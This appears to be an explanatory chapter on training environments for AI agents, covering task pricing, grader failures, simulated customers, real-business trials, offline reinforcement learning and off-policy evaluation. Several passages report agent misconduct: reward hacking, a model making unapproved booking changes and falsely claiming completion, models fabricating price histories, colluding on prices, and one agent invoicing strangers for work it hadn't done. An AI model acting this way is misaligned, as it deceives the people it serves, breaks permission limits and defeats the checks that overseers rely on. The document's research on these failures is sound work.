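Somebody also has to build the tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argued that AI companies should pay a lot for them. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, so it gains if buyers agree. They expected an average attempt to reach 500,000 tokens within a year. They priced these at $15 per million, which was what customers paid for output from the model Grok 4, and assumed 64 attempts per task:

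$$500{,}000\times\frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000}\times 64=\$480$$

If a company uses the task in five training runs, the computing costs $2,400. A badly made $100 task would waste most of that money, so Mechanize predicted that companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

Ryan Greenblatt's estimate in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) is much lower. He guessed that each task would take 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 in total. Mechanize's figure of 320 attempts (64 in each of five runs) is well within his range. They therefore disagree about the cost of each attempt, which Mechanize puts at $7.50.

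Mechanize uses the price customers pay for computing, which makes sense if the company could otherwise have sold it, but the machines probably cost less to run. The cost also depends on the length of the attempt. Wang and colleagues' largest repository-building run cost an estimated $15 an episode. Mechanize's figure therefore looks reasonable for very long software tasks, and Greenblatt's for shorter ones.

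Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter. Most tasks sold for $200 to $2,000. A few complex software tasks cost $20,000, and exclusive rights multiplied the price by four or five. A copy of a website cost about $20,000, and a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack cost about $300,000. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 300 tasks, the Slack copy would add $1,000 to the cost of each.

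These prices came about five months after Mechanize's forecast. Most were above the $100 that Mechanize considered foolish, but a few thousand dollars was not yet normal. Total spending on environments was also small compared with spending on computing. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026 was around $19 billion, though that covers much more than reinforcement learning. Mechanize argues well against buying junk, but its argument doesn't determine how much a good task should cost, because expensive computing is no reason to pay $3,000 for a task if a builder can make an equally good one for $300.

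### How graders go wrong

Each common way of grading long work lets through different mistakes.

| Grader | Bad work it can pass | Good work it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests | A clumsy design, or a solution the agent looked up | A valid solution that the tests didn't anticipate |
| Check of the final database | Rude or confusing service | A different but acceptable outcome |
| Model judge that reads only the reply | A false claim that the work is done | An unusual answer that doesn't match the reference |
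| Model judge that can also inspect the records and transcript | A mistake buried in a very long transcript | A sound approach that the judge misunderstands |

In one ThinkingBox task, a traveller wants to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. According to Kundu and Milletari, the Qwen model changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money and told the traveller everything was done. A judge that read only the reply could easily have marked these attempts as successful. The database check caught the unapproved changes, and after training the model did not change the booking in any of 20 attempts.

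Many tasks have no single correct final state, so the builder writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a model judge to apply. Corecraft's judge applies its rubric to the agent's final reply, and the reward is the share of criteria satisfied. This gives more information than a pass or fail, but a serious violation can lower the reward only slightly. An agent that meets nine of ten criteria but breaks the tenth, "don't issue a refund without approval", gets 0.9, whereas it would get zero under ThinkingBox's multiplicative reward.

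In *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work*, Rayan Garg (2026), whose company Theta sells environments, argues for giving the judge more access. In a task to repair a failed software deployment, for example, the agent's record shows only that it requested a new deployment. The judge has to inspect the live system to find out whether the repair worked, and its access should be read-only so that it can't change what it is grading. It also needs a searchable transcript, because a long attempt may not fit in its context window. Detailed rubrics can also be a problem, because a judge may apply a long list inconsistently.

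The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about *reward hacking*, in which the model gets a high score without doing the task. For instance, a coding agent might find the bug fix in a later version of the repository. A loophole matters more in training than in a test because the wrong score also changes the model. If one attempt in sixteen succeeds by cheating and the rest fail, the update makes the cheat more common in later attempts.

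Loopholes can also hide broken tasks. Buyers often want a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, partly because a task that no attempt solves may be impossible. But an impossible task would meet that requirement if enough attempts exploited a loophole. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that making a grader robust takes "many many iterations", which helps explain the price of a good task.

### Customers who are too helpful

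A mock shop also needs customers, and a language model usually plays them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

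The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start and tended to accept the agent's mistakes. This raised the agent's success rate above what it achieved with people. An agent trained on such customers would get little practice at asking for a missing order number or calming somebody down. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically, so better models alone may not fix this. The automatic pass/fail score also had little relation to how people rated the service.

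In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the error was less uniform in retail tasks. Simulated users made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Using a different model to play the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, nearly as much as the whole gain from training in Corecraft. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

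Rare events are a different problem, because a simulation includes only those its designer thought of. Andon Labs added dishonest and bankrupt suppliers to Vending-Bench 2 after running real vending machines. The designer also has to decide how often rare events occur. Something that happens to a shop once in ten years would appear in fewer than 1% of simulated months, too seldom for the agent to learn much from it. Including it in every tenth month gives the agent practice but also teaches it to expect the event that often.

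A model may also recognise that the problems in a simulated workplace are staged. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled from the original paper that every product had a set price sensitivity. It assumed that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and a customer's complaint was an exam question. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it finished twelfth.

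Simulated workplaces can easily omit harm that arrives late. Vending-Bench 2 scores only the bank balance at the end of the year, so cheating a supplier doesn't lower the score unless the supplier reacts before then. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories when bargaining, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. When several models ran competing machines, they coordinated prices, and one soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). If the balance were the reward in training, updates would reinforce such behaviour whenever it raised the balance.

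### Fifteen real businesses

Andon Labs has since run the test with real money. For its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026, three models each started five online businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and a browser, and the models were not allowed to send unsolicited messages to potential customers (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All fifteen businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models.

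| Model | Sales | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending little and selling nothing. The $113 gap between it and Fable is only about 1.3 standard errors, so with five businesses per model, the order could be luck. But the result illustrates a danger of short episodes. If a trainer had scored all fifteen businesses as one group by profit, the largest advantage would have gone to the business that lost $18 without making a sale.

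Fable, which ranked twelfth in the simulation, made eleven of the twelve real sales. It turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. These results can't show how well skill in the simulation carries over, because starting a company in three days is very different from running a vending machine for a year.

The trials do show why developers would rather not train in the real economy. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300 and a computer for 72 hours, and none earned any money. One invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done, though Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Another spammed about 780 job seekers after taking their email addresses from public discussions. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports a better result in Stockholm,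 but it covers only one café, and the novelty may have attracted customers.

None of these trials measured how training a model in a simulated business changed its performance in a real one. The closest evidence comes from other simulations. After training at the mock parts seller, GLM 4.6 gained 7.4 points on a separate retail benchmark and 6.8 points on a set of long tasks involving many software tools. Mehta and colleagues, who reported these gains, work for Surge AI, which sells environments. *AgentMercury* (2026), which used machine-built business tasks for training, reports gains in seven of eight areas of unfamiliar office work.

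Those gains make it unlikely that the models learned only the quirks of one mock company, but the outside benchmarks may share its faults, such as overly helpful customers. High benchmark scores also don't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index.

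Some builders now tie their simulations more closely to real businesses. *MiniCorp* (2026), a simulated online retailer run by agents, checks its market against patterns from studies of real markets, partly so that agents don't learn to exploit the simulator's flaws. Petersson (2026), a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes in *Vending-Bench* how the company is turning the operating histories of its real cafés and stores into repeatable tests. A café's history shows how customers responded to the prices it charged, but the builder still has to guess how they would have responded to different prices.

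## Learning a policy from recorded decisions

A shop that has traded for ten years has 120 months of orders, prices and sales on file. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on records like these without any new trials, so no update has to wait for a month to end. Each entry in the data has four parts:

$$(s_t,\;a_t,\;r_t,\;s_{t+1})$$

Each recorded decision includes the state, the action taken, the reward that followed, and the next state. The person or system that made the decisions is called the *behaviour policy*, $\pi_\beta$.

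The simplest way to use the records is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions. It does not use the rewards, so it copies the manager's bad habits along with the good ones. Offline reinforcement learning uses the rewards to look for a policy that does better than the manager.

### Two mediocre months

Suppose the file covers only two months, with two decisions in each:

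| Month | Supplier | Profit, first half | Stock at mid-month | Pricing | Profit, second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Cheap | $300 | 50 cartons | Discount | $100 | $400 |
| June | Expensive | $100 | 50 cartons | Full price | $300 | $400 |

The best plan, buying from the cheap supplier and then charging full price, earns $600, but nobody has done both in the same month. Copying the records earns $400 on average. Copying only the better month doesn't help, because both months earned the same amount.

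*Q-learning* can find the $600 plan. It trains a function $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and making the best choices afterwards. This is temporal-difference learning with a maximum in the target:

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

With $\gamma=1$, charging full price at mid-month is worth $300 and discounting is worth $100, so the maximum is $300. The cheap supplier is then worth 300 + 300 = $600 and the expensive one 100 + 300 = $400. Researchers call this *stitching* because it joins the good half of one record to the good half of another.

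Stitching works here because both months pass through the same state. If the cheap supplier's cartons were about to expire, the state "50 cartons" would omit that fact, and charging full price might not earn $300. Adding the expiry date to the state would prevent this mistake but, as with the web-page visitors, would leave less data to pool.

### Errors that nobody corrects

The maximum covers every action, including those that don't appear in the records. Suppose the manager could have charged ten other prices, each of which would really have earned $200. The network estimates a value for all ten anyway. If its errors are random with a standard deviation of $100, the highest of the ten estimates will average about $354. Q-learning then picks an untried price that earns $200 over the full price that earns $300. The estimated value of the supplier is wrong too, because its target includes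 the same maximum.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would try the new price, earn $200, and lower its estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline training lacks this correction. Another ten years of records at the same two prices wouldn't correct the estimate.

The underlying problem is *distribution shift*, the mismatch between the recorded states and actions and those the new policy produces. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats it as the key challenge. Training evaluates actions that nobody took, but only in recorded states. Once the policy is running, its choices can also lead to unrecorded states.

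### Penalising unrecorded actions

The method that Kumar and colleagues proposed, conservative Q-learning, lowers the estimated value of actions that the new policy favours more than the records do. It minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the set of records and $y$ is the usual temporal-difference target. The first term pushes down the values of the new policy's actions, the next pushes up the values of recorded actions, and the last keeps the estimates close to their targets. If $Q$ is a simple table with one entry per state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives

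$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

If the manager charged full price in 10% of months and the new policy would do so in 90%, the ratio is 9 and the penalty is $8\alpha$. With $\alpha=\$10$, full price drops from $300 to $220 and still beats the discount, which rises from $100 to $109. With $\alpha=\$30$, full price drops to $60 and the discount rises to $127, so training pushes the policy back towards discounting.

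Conservative Q-learning therefore gives up some good actions because people rarely took them. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in return, a large enough $\alpha$ makes the method very unlikely to overestimate a policy's value. For simplicity, their proof assumes that the records include every action in every recorded state, which real records don't. Choosing $\alpha$ is hard without new trials to test the policy.

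Kim and Oh try to reduce excess pessimism in value estimates by using several recorded steps in each target (*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They report consistent gains over single-step methods on D4RL, a standard set of offline benchmarks.

### Never evaluating them

Implicit Q-learning avoids unrecorded actions altogether. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum with a lopsided average of the values of recorded actions. They train a state value $V(s)$ to minimise

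$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big|\tau-\mathbf 1[Q(s,a)<V(s)]\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

and train $Q(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma V(s')$. At $\tau=0.5$, $V$ is the ordinary average. At $\tau=0.9$, an error counts nine times as much when $V$ is too low as when it is too high, so $V$ moves towards the best recorded action. If full price and the discount are equally common, $V$ at mid-month is $200 with $\tau=0.5$ and $280 with $\tau=0.9$. The cheap supplier is then worth $580, close to the true $600.

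The policy learns to imitate the recorded decisions, each weighted by $\exp(\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s)))$. With $\beta=0.01$ per dollar, full price gets 7.4 times the weight of the discount, so the policy chooses full price 88% of the time.

This method can't find a price that nobody charged, and it undervalues good actions that are rare in the data. If the manager charged full price only once in a hundred months, $V$ at mid-month would be about $117 with $\tau=0.9$. Raising $\tau$ helps, but Kostrikov and colleagues warn that it makes training harder.

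### Conditioning on a high return

A third approach does without value functions. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, use a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and label each step of a recording with the reward still to come:

$$\hat R_t=r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_H$$

The network learns to predict each recorded action from the current state, the steps before it, and the *return-to-go*, which is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. To run the policy, the user sets a high target return, and the software subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives. Training doesn't choose actions by maximizing estimated values, so it avoids favoring actions whose values are overestimated. It also doesn't need a discount factor.

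However, the method can't reliably stitch. In the shop example, both months start with a return-to-go of $400, so the label doesn't distinguish between the suppliers. If the user requests $600, which is in neither record, the first choice is a guess. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) proves this limitation with a similar two-step example that involves no chance.

Luck is an even bigger problem for a shop. Suppose a normal order always earns $300, while a huge order of ice cream earns $1,000 in the one month in ten that has a heatwave and loses $100 in the others. The huge order earns only $10 on average, but every $1,000 month in the records began with one, so a user who requests $1,000 will get a policy that places the huge order. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this happens even with infinite data. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) fixes the problem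 by replacing the actual returns with expected ones, but this requires an accurate model of how the environment behaves. Implicit Q-learning avoids the problem more simply, because $Q$ averages over chance outcomes before the lopsided average compares actions.

Kostrikov and colleagues compared the three remedies on D4RL's simulated robots. The scores below are averages, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance:

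| Method | Nine walking and running datasets | Four medium and large mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying all records | 51.9 | 0 |
| Copying the best 10% | 74.0 | 5.3 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 0 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 77.6 | 36.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 76.9 | 57.1 |

Many of the walking and running datasets contain near-optimal episodes, so copying the best ones works about as well as any other method. The maze datasets contain few or no good complete routes, so a policy has to stitch together parts of different routes. If a company's records include some really good months, copying those may therefore be enough.

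### Errors that pile up

Seohong Park, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Q-learning is not yet scalable* that these value-based methods aren't ready for tasks with more than about 100 meaningful decisions. In Q-learning, the training target includes the network's own estimate for the next state, whereas in next-token prediction it is a word that somebody wrote. Any error in that estimate carries into the estimate for the state before it, and then into the one before that. If every step adds an overestimate of $1, an estimate made 300 decisions before the end is $300 too high.

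One remedy is the *n-step return*, which uses $n$ recorded rewards before it uses an estimate:

$$r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n-1}+\gamma^n Q(s_{t+n},a')$$

With $n=25$, the estimate passes back only 12 times over 300 decisions, so the error would be $12.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this explanation with a simulated combination lock. The lock has $H$ states in a row, with two actions in each. The right action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The researchers trained one-step and 64-step versions of Q-learning on records that covered all the states evenly, with $H$ ranging from 256 to 4,096.

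As the lock got longer, the one-step version's performance fell faster than the other version's. Both versions matched their training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and slower learning rates helped little or not at all. The comparison is good evidence that the errors accumulate, since the true values were the same for both versions.

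### A billion recorded steps

Park and colleagues tested whether enough data would solve the problem. They generated up to a billion recorded steps for each of four simulated robot tasks, about 1,000 times as many as usual. A humanoid had to walk through a giant maze, and a robot arm had to solve two button puzzles and rearrange eight cubes. The recordings showed scripted robots wandering or moving things at random. To give the algorithms a fair chance, they supplied exact positions instead of camera images and removed test goals that the data might not cover.

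None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely with the eight cubes. Their scores often stopped improving well short of 100%, however much data they had. A network with 591 million parameters, 35 times the usual size, took eight days to train and still didn't master the tasks.

Reducing the horizon did help. The team's method, SHARSA, divides the work between two policies. The upper policy learns from the recordings to propose states the robot might reach $n$ steps later, and a value function trained on $n$-step returns picks the best of several proposals. The lower policy copies how the recorded robots got from one state to another. In a shop, a proposed state might be 30 cartons and $2,000 left on Friday.

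Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, give success rates on the same billion-step datasets, along with those of two newer methods:

| Method | Giant maze | 4×5 puzzle | 4×6 puzzle | Eight cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 3% | 20% | 17% | 0% |
| n-step returns | 78% | 92% | 53% | 0% |
| SHARSA | 42% | 90% | 55% | 15% |
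| Transitive RL | 79% | 97% | 51% | 0% |
| DCRL | 93% | 100% | 87% | 5% |

Switching to n-step returns accounts for most of the improvement on the maze and the puzzles. SHARSA's subgoals matter most for the cubes, but on the maze SHARSA does worse than n-step returns alone.

However, an n-step return includes the effects of later mistakes in the recorded decisions. In the two-month example with $n=2$, the cheap supplier's value includes the discount that the manager actually offered in May, so both suppliers are worth $400 and the method no longer finds the stitched plan. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* notes that such methods assume the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over short stretches. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training on segments of a fixed length can make good and bad policies impossible to tell apart,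 even with unlimited data. So $n$ has to be large enough to limit the errors and small enough to leave out most of the manager's mistakes.

### Splitting the route in half

Fixed segments also reduce the number of estimates in the chain only by a constant factor. If the task becomes ten times as long, so does the chain. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, instead estimate a long route by combining two shorter ones. Let $V(s,g)=\gamma^{d}$, where $d$ is the smallest number of steps from state $s$ to goal $g$. Then for any state $w$ in between,

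$$V(s,g)\;\ge\;V(s,w)\,V(w,g)$$

with equality if $w$ lies on a shortest route. If training always splits the route in the middle, a 1,000-step route needs about 10 rounds of combining instead of 1,000.

Transitive RL splits recorded routes at random points and in no particular order, so it may combine the estimates for two pieces before either is accurate. Jeon and Lee's method, DCRL, splits each route at the midpoint and trains the shortest pieces first. Reversing that order cut its success rate in the giant maze from 93% to 18%. On the combination lock, DCRL's errors barely changed as the number of states rose from 256 to 2,048. These results support Park's diagnosis, but Jeon and Lee point out that the cube tasks are harder for DCRL than the maze despite their shorter horizons, so length can't be the only difficulty.

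Both methods assume that an action always has the same result and that the task is to reach a particular state. Neither is true of a shop, where demand varies and the aim is profit.

The amount of data is another obstacle. At 300 decisions a month, one shop would need about 280,000 years to record a billion decisions. *QHyer* (2026) tested the newer methods on standard-sized datasets for a task with two cubes, where SHARSA succeeded 49% of the time and Transitive RL only 1.6%. With 100,000 recorded steps, the five methods in *PathBridger* (2026) had average success rates between 4% and 30% across eight tasks. Jeon and Lee also used 1,239 recordings of a robot arm to train policies that had to complete four jobs in a row. DCRL completed all four in 8% of attempts, compared with 3% for the best method with subgoals and 0% for the rest.

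### Recorded work by language-model agents

Stitching is difficult for language-model agents because their transcripts rarely coincide, so recent methods for training them offline mostly use recordings as starting points.

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded a model writing and revising programs over several turns, then cut the recordings off at different points. The model being trained continues each recording with a single new program. This raised the success rates of two 8-billion-parameter models on a coding benchmark by up to 9.0 and 6.2 percentage points, which matched two methods that train on the whole multi-turn task. Each new program still has to be scored, so the training isn't fully offline, but the long part of the episode is already recorded.

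COBALT can train each step separately because one good program can make up for all the bad ones before it. A shop that has run out of cash can't recover with one good order, so training each step separately would miss the long-term effects of the shop's decisions.

*SAPD* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, doesn't use the environment at all. It divides recordings into single decisions and has the model write its own response to each recorded history. The model learns by *distillation*, in which a teacher model guides its responses, and an estimate of how good each step was relative to others keeps training stable. This saves the cost of building and running a simulated workplace. But the model's new responses are never carried out, so it can't learn about consequences that the recordings don't contain.

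### What real records leave out

Most of this research uses simulators, where a script can produce as much varied data as needed. D4RL also includes recordings of people controlling a simulated robotic hand, which are somewhat closer to real records. Kostrikov and colleagues found that implicit Q-learning scored 71.5 at turning a pen, compared with 63.9 for copying the recorded actions. But no method scored above 10 on the other three tasks, which involved using a hammer, opening a door and moving an object.

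Operating records usually lack variety, because a competent manager does much the same thing every time. If she always reorders milk when 20 cartons are left, ten years of records contain nothing about reordering at 40. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) notes that data from a single policy makes distribution shift worse, since the new policy can easily move outside that narrow range. A shop can reduce the problem by randomly varying harmless decisions, such as whether to reorder at 15, 20 or 25 cartons. This costs a little profit now but makes the records much more useful later.

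Records also rarely include the reasons for a decision. Suppose the manager triples her order because a friend told her about a street festival. The records show a large order followed by excellent sales, but not the festival. An algorithm trained on them may treat the order as the cause of the sales and triple it in an ordinary week. The penalties for unrecorded actions don't prevent this, because the records include large orders. Recording what the manager knew would help more than improving the algorithm.

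Recorded decisions often lack rewards. When the task is to reach a particular state, a trainer can treat any state reached later in a recording as the goal. Park and colleagues used this method to train on recordings without rewards. A shop, however, needs a measure of profit for each decision, and its accounts may show only a monthly total. Sales figures can also understate demand. If the shop had 20 cartons and sold them all, customers might have wanted 20 or 60. Recorded sales would be 20 in both cases, so a policy trained on them would not learn that ordering more could increase sales.

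## Estimating from records how a new policy would do

Suppose a policy learned from the shop's records is predicted to make $600 a month, while the shop makes $400 under its manager. Trying the policy could lose money, and one month's profit is too noisy to show whether it is better. *Off-policy evaluation* uses the existing records to estimate how well a policy would do if somebody ran it. An error in the estimate can lead people to discard a useful policy or to run an expensive trial of a bad one, which in medicine could injure patients.

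### Reweighting the records

A standard method is *importance sampling*. Under a policy $\pi$, the chance of a particular episode $\tau$ is

$$P_\pi(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The new policy's average return is therefore

$$V=\sum_\tau P_{\text{new}}(\tau)\,R(\tau)=\sum_\tau P_\beta(\tau)\,\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{P_\beta(\tau)}\,R(\tau)$$

where $P_\beta$ is the chance of the episode under the behaviour policy. The second sum is an average over episodes like those in the records. In the ratio, the terms for the environment cancel, because customers react the same way to a price whoever set it. Only the action probabilities remain:

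$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iR_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_\beta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

The same ratios correct for stale data in training. The method needs no model of the shop, but it needs the old policy's probabilities, and the old policy must sometimes have taken every action the new one would take.

Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at each step, and the new policy is deterministic. Each recorded action that matches the new policy's choice doubles the weight, and a single mismatch makes it zero.

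| Decisions per episode | Share of records that match | Weight of a match | Expected matches in 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 2 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 0.01 |

With 20 decisions, there is a 99% chance that no record matches, and the estimate is then zero. If one month with a $400 profit does match, the estimate is about $42,000. Both estimates are far off. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the right value over many sets of records, but that doesn't help someone with only one set.

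*Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. The single matching month then gives an estimate of $400, which is plausible but still based on only one month. This method adds some bias but makes the estimate much less noisy.

A useful check is the *effective sample size*, which *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes as the number of full-information examples that the records provide:

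$$n_e=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Equal weights give $n_e=n$. If ten of 10,000 records match and the rest have zero weight, $n_e$ is 10.

Policies closer to the old one are much easier to evaluate. If the new policy takes its preferred action only 60% of the time, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and the effective sample is about 68% of the records after 10 decisions and 46% after 20. Over the shop's 300 decisions a month, it still drops to about one record in 130,000.

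### Predicting the outcome instead

*Fitted Q-evaluation* trains a network to predict the new policy's return. Its training target is

$$r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{new}}(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')$$

This target is the same as Q-learning's, except that it uses an average over the new policy's actions instead of the maximum. The estimate is the average of the predictions over the starting states.

In the two-month shop example, neither month matches the $600 plan, so importance sampling returns zero. Fitted Q-evaluation combines the two months and returns $600. Like Q-learning, it assumes the state includes everything that matters, and the records can't correct its estimates for prices that nobody charged.

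A *doubly robust* estimate combines the two methods. For a single decision, it is

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_i\left[\hat V(s_i)+\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_\beta(a_i\mid s_i)}\big(r_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

The doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction and adds a weighted average of the model's errors on recorded decisions. With enough data, the estimate is accurate if either the model or the old policy's action probabilities are correct. Longer episodes need a correction at every step, and the weights still multiply across steps. If no recorded decisions match the new policy's, the estimate is just the model's prediction.

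Weighting by state avoids the long product. It weights each recorded reward by

$$\frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_\beta(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}$$

where $d(s)$ is how often a policy reaches state $s$. A day on which the shop had 20 cartons then counts towards the estimate, however the stock got to 20. Somebody has to estimate how often the new policy would reach each state, and the state again has to include everything that matters. The method does little for a language-model agent whose state is its whole transcript. Only one sequence of actions leads to each transcript, so the state weight is the full product again.

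### An unrecorded festival

All four methods can give wrong estimates, with no sign of error, when the records omit something that affected both the decision and its outcome, such as the street festival that led the manager to place a large order. Suppose that in one week out of ten she hears about a festival, places a large order and earns $1,000. In another, she places a large order on a hunch and loses $100. In the other eight, she orders normally and earns $300 each week.

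If the records don't mention festivals, huge orders seem to earn $450 on average. All the methods therefore estimate that a policy of always placing them would earn $450 a week, when it would actually earn $10. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the error, because 104 of the 520 weeks in ten years, or a fifth, match the policy. More weeks of records would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

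Importance sampling avoids this problem if software chose the orders at random and logged the true probabilities, because then a festival can't have influenced the choice. The other methods can still give wrong estimates if the state omits something that affects later decisions. Doctors don't log the probability of each dose they prescribe, so medical researchers have to estimate it.

### The AI Clinician

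Sepsis, in which an infection causes life-threatening organ damage, became the standard medical test case. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses for each patient are uncertain. In 2018, a team led by researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses of both.

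*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes a system that learned from 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. The system divided each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 states. The reward was survival for 90 days. The researchers used weighted importance sampling to evaluate the policy on records from other American hospitals.

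Imperial BRC (2018), the research centre that announced the result, said that the system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time, and that mortality was lowest when the doses doctors gave happened to match its recommendations.

The second claim is weak evidence. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had already made the same comparison for a similar sepsis policy. Patients died least often when their doses matched the policy's, but the pattern was much the same for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, while most of the recommended doses were small, so the patients whose doses were close to the recommendation were largely those who were less ill.

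Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, also counted how many patients contributed to an importance-sampling estimate. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had received exactly the treatment the learned policy recommended. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for all patients. A policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. One weighted estimator ranked never treating anyone above every other policy. A doubly robust estimator ranked the learned policy highest, but its underlying model was far too optimistic. The model predicted a score of about 70, when a score of about 50 already meant that no patient died.

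When critics led by Russell Jeter tried to reproduce the AI Clinician, they found that a no-drug policy also usually outscored the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that this evaluation keeps only the patients who got no drugs, and those patients are the healthiest. They argued that their own policy doesn't benefit in this way, because on average it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. They also objected that the critics had used a different model and far fewer patients.

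The reply shows that the AI Clinician isn't simply a policy of giving no drugs, but not that the patients whose treatment matched its recommendations were typical, which the estimate requires. Komorowski and colleagues also reported that their model of patients predicted a mortality of 22.47%, when the actual mortality was 22.5%. That prediction was for the doctors' policy, so it is weak evidence about doses that doctors seldom gave. They agreed that the system was far from ready for clinical use and needed prospective tests (tests on new patients).

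### Better methods, the same records

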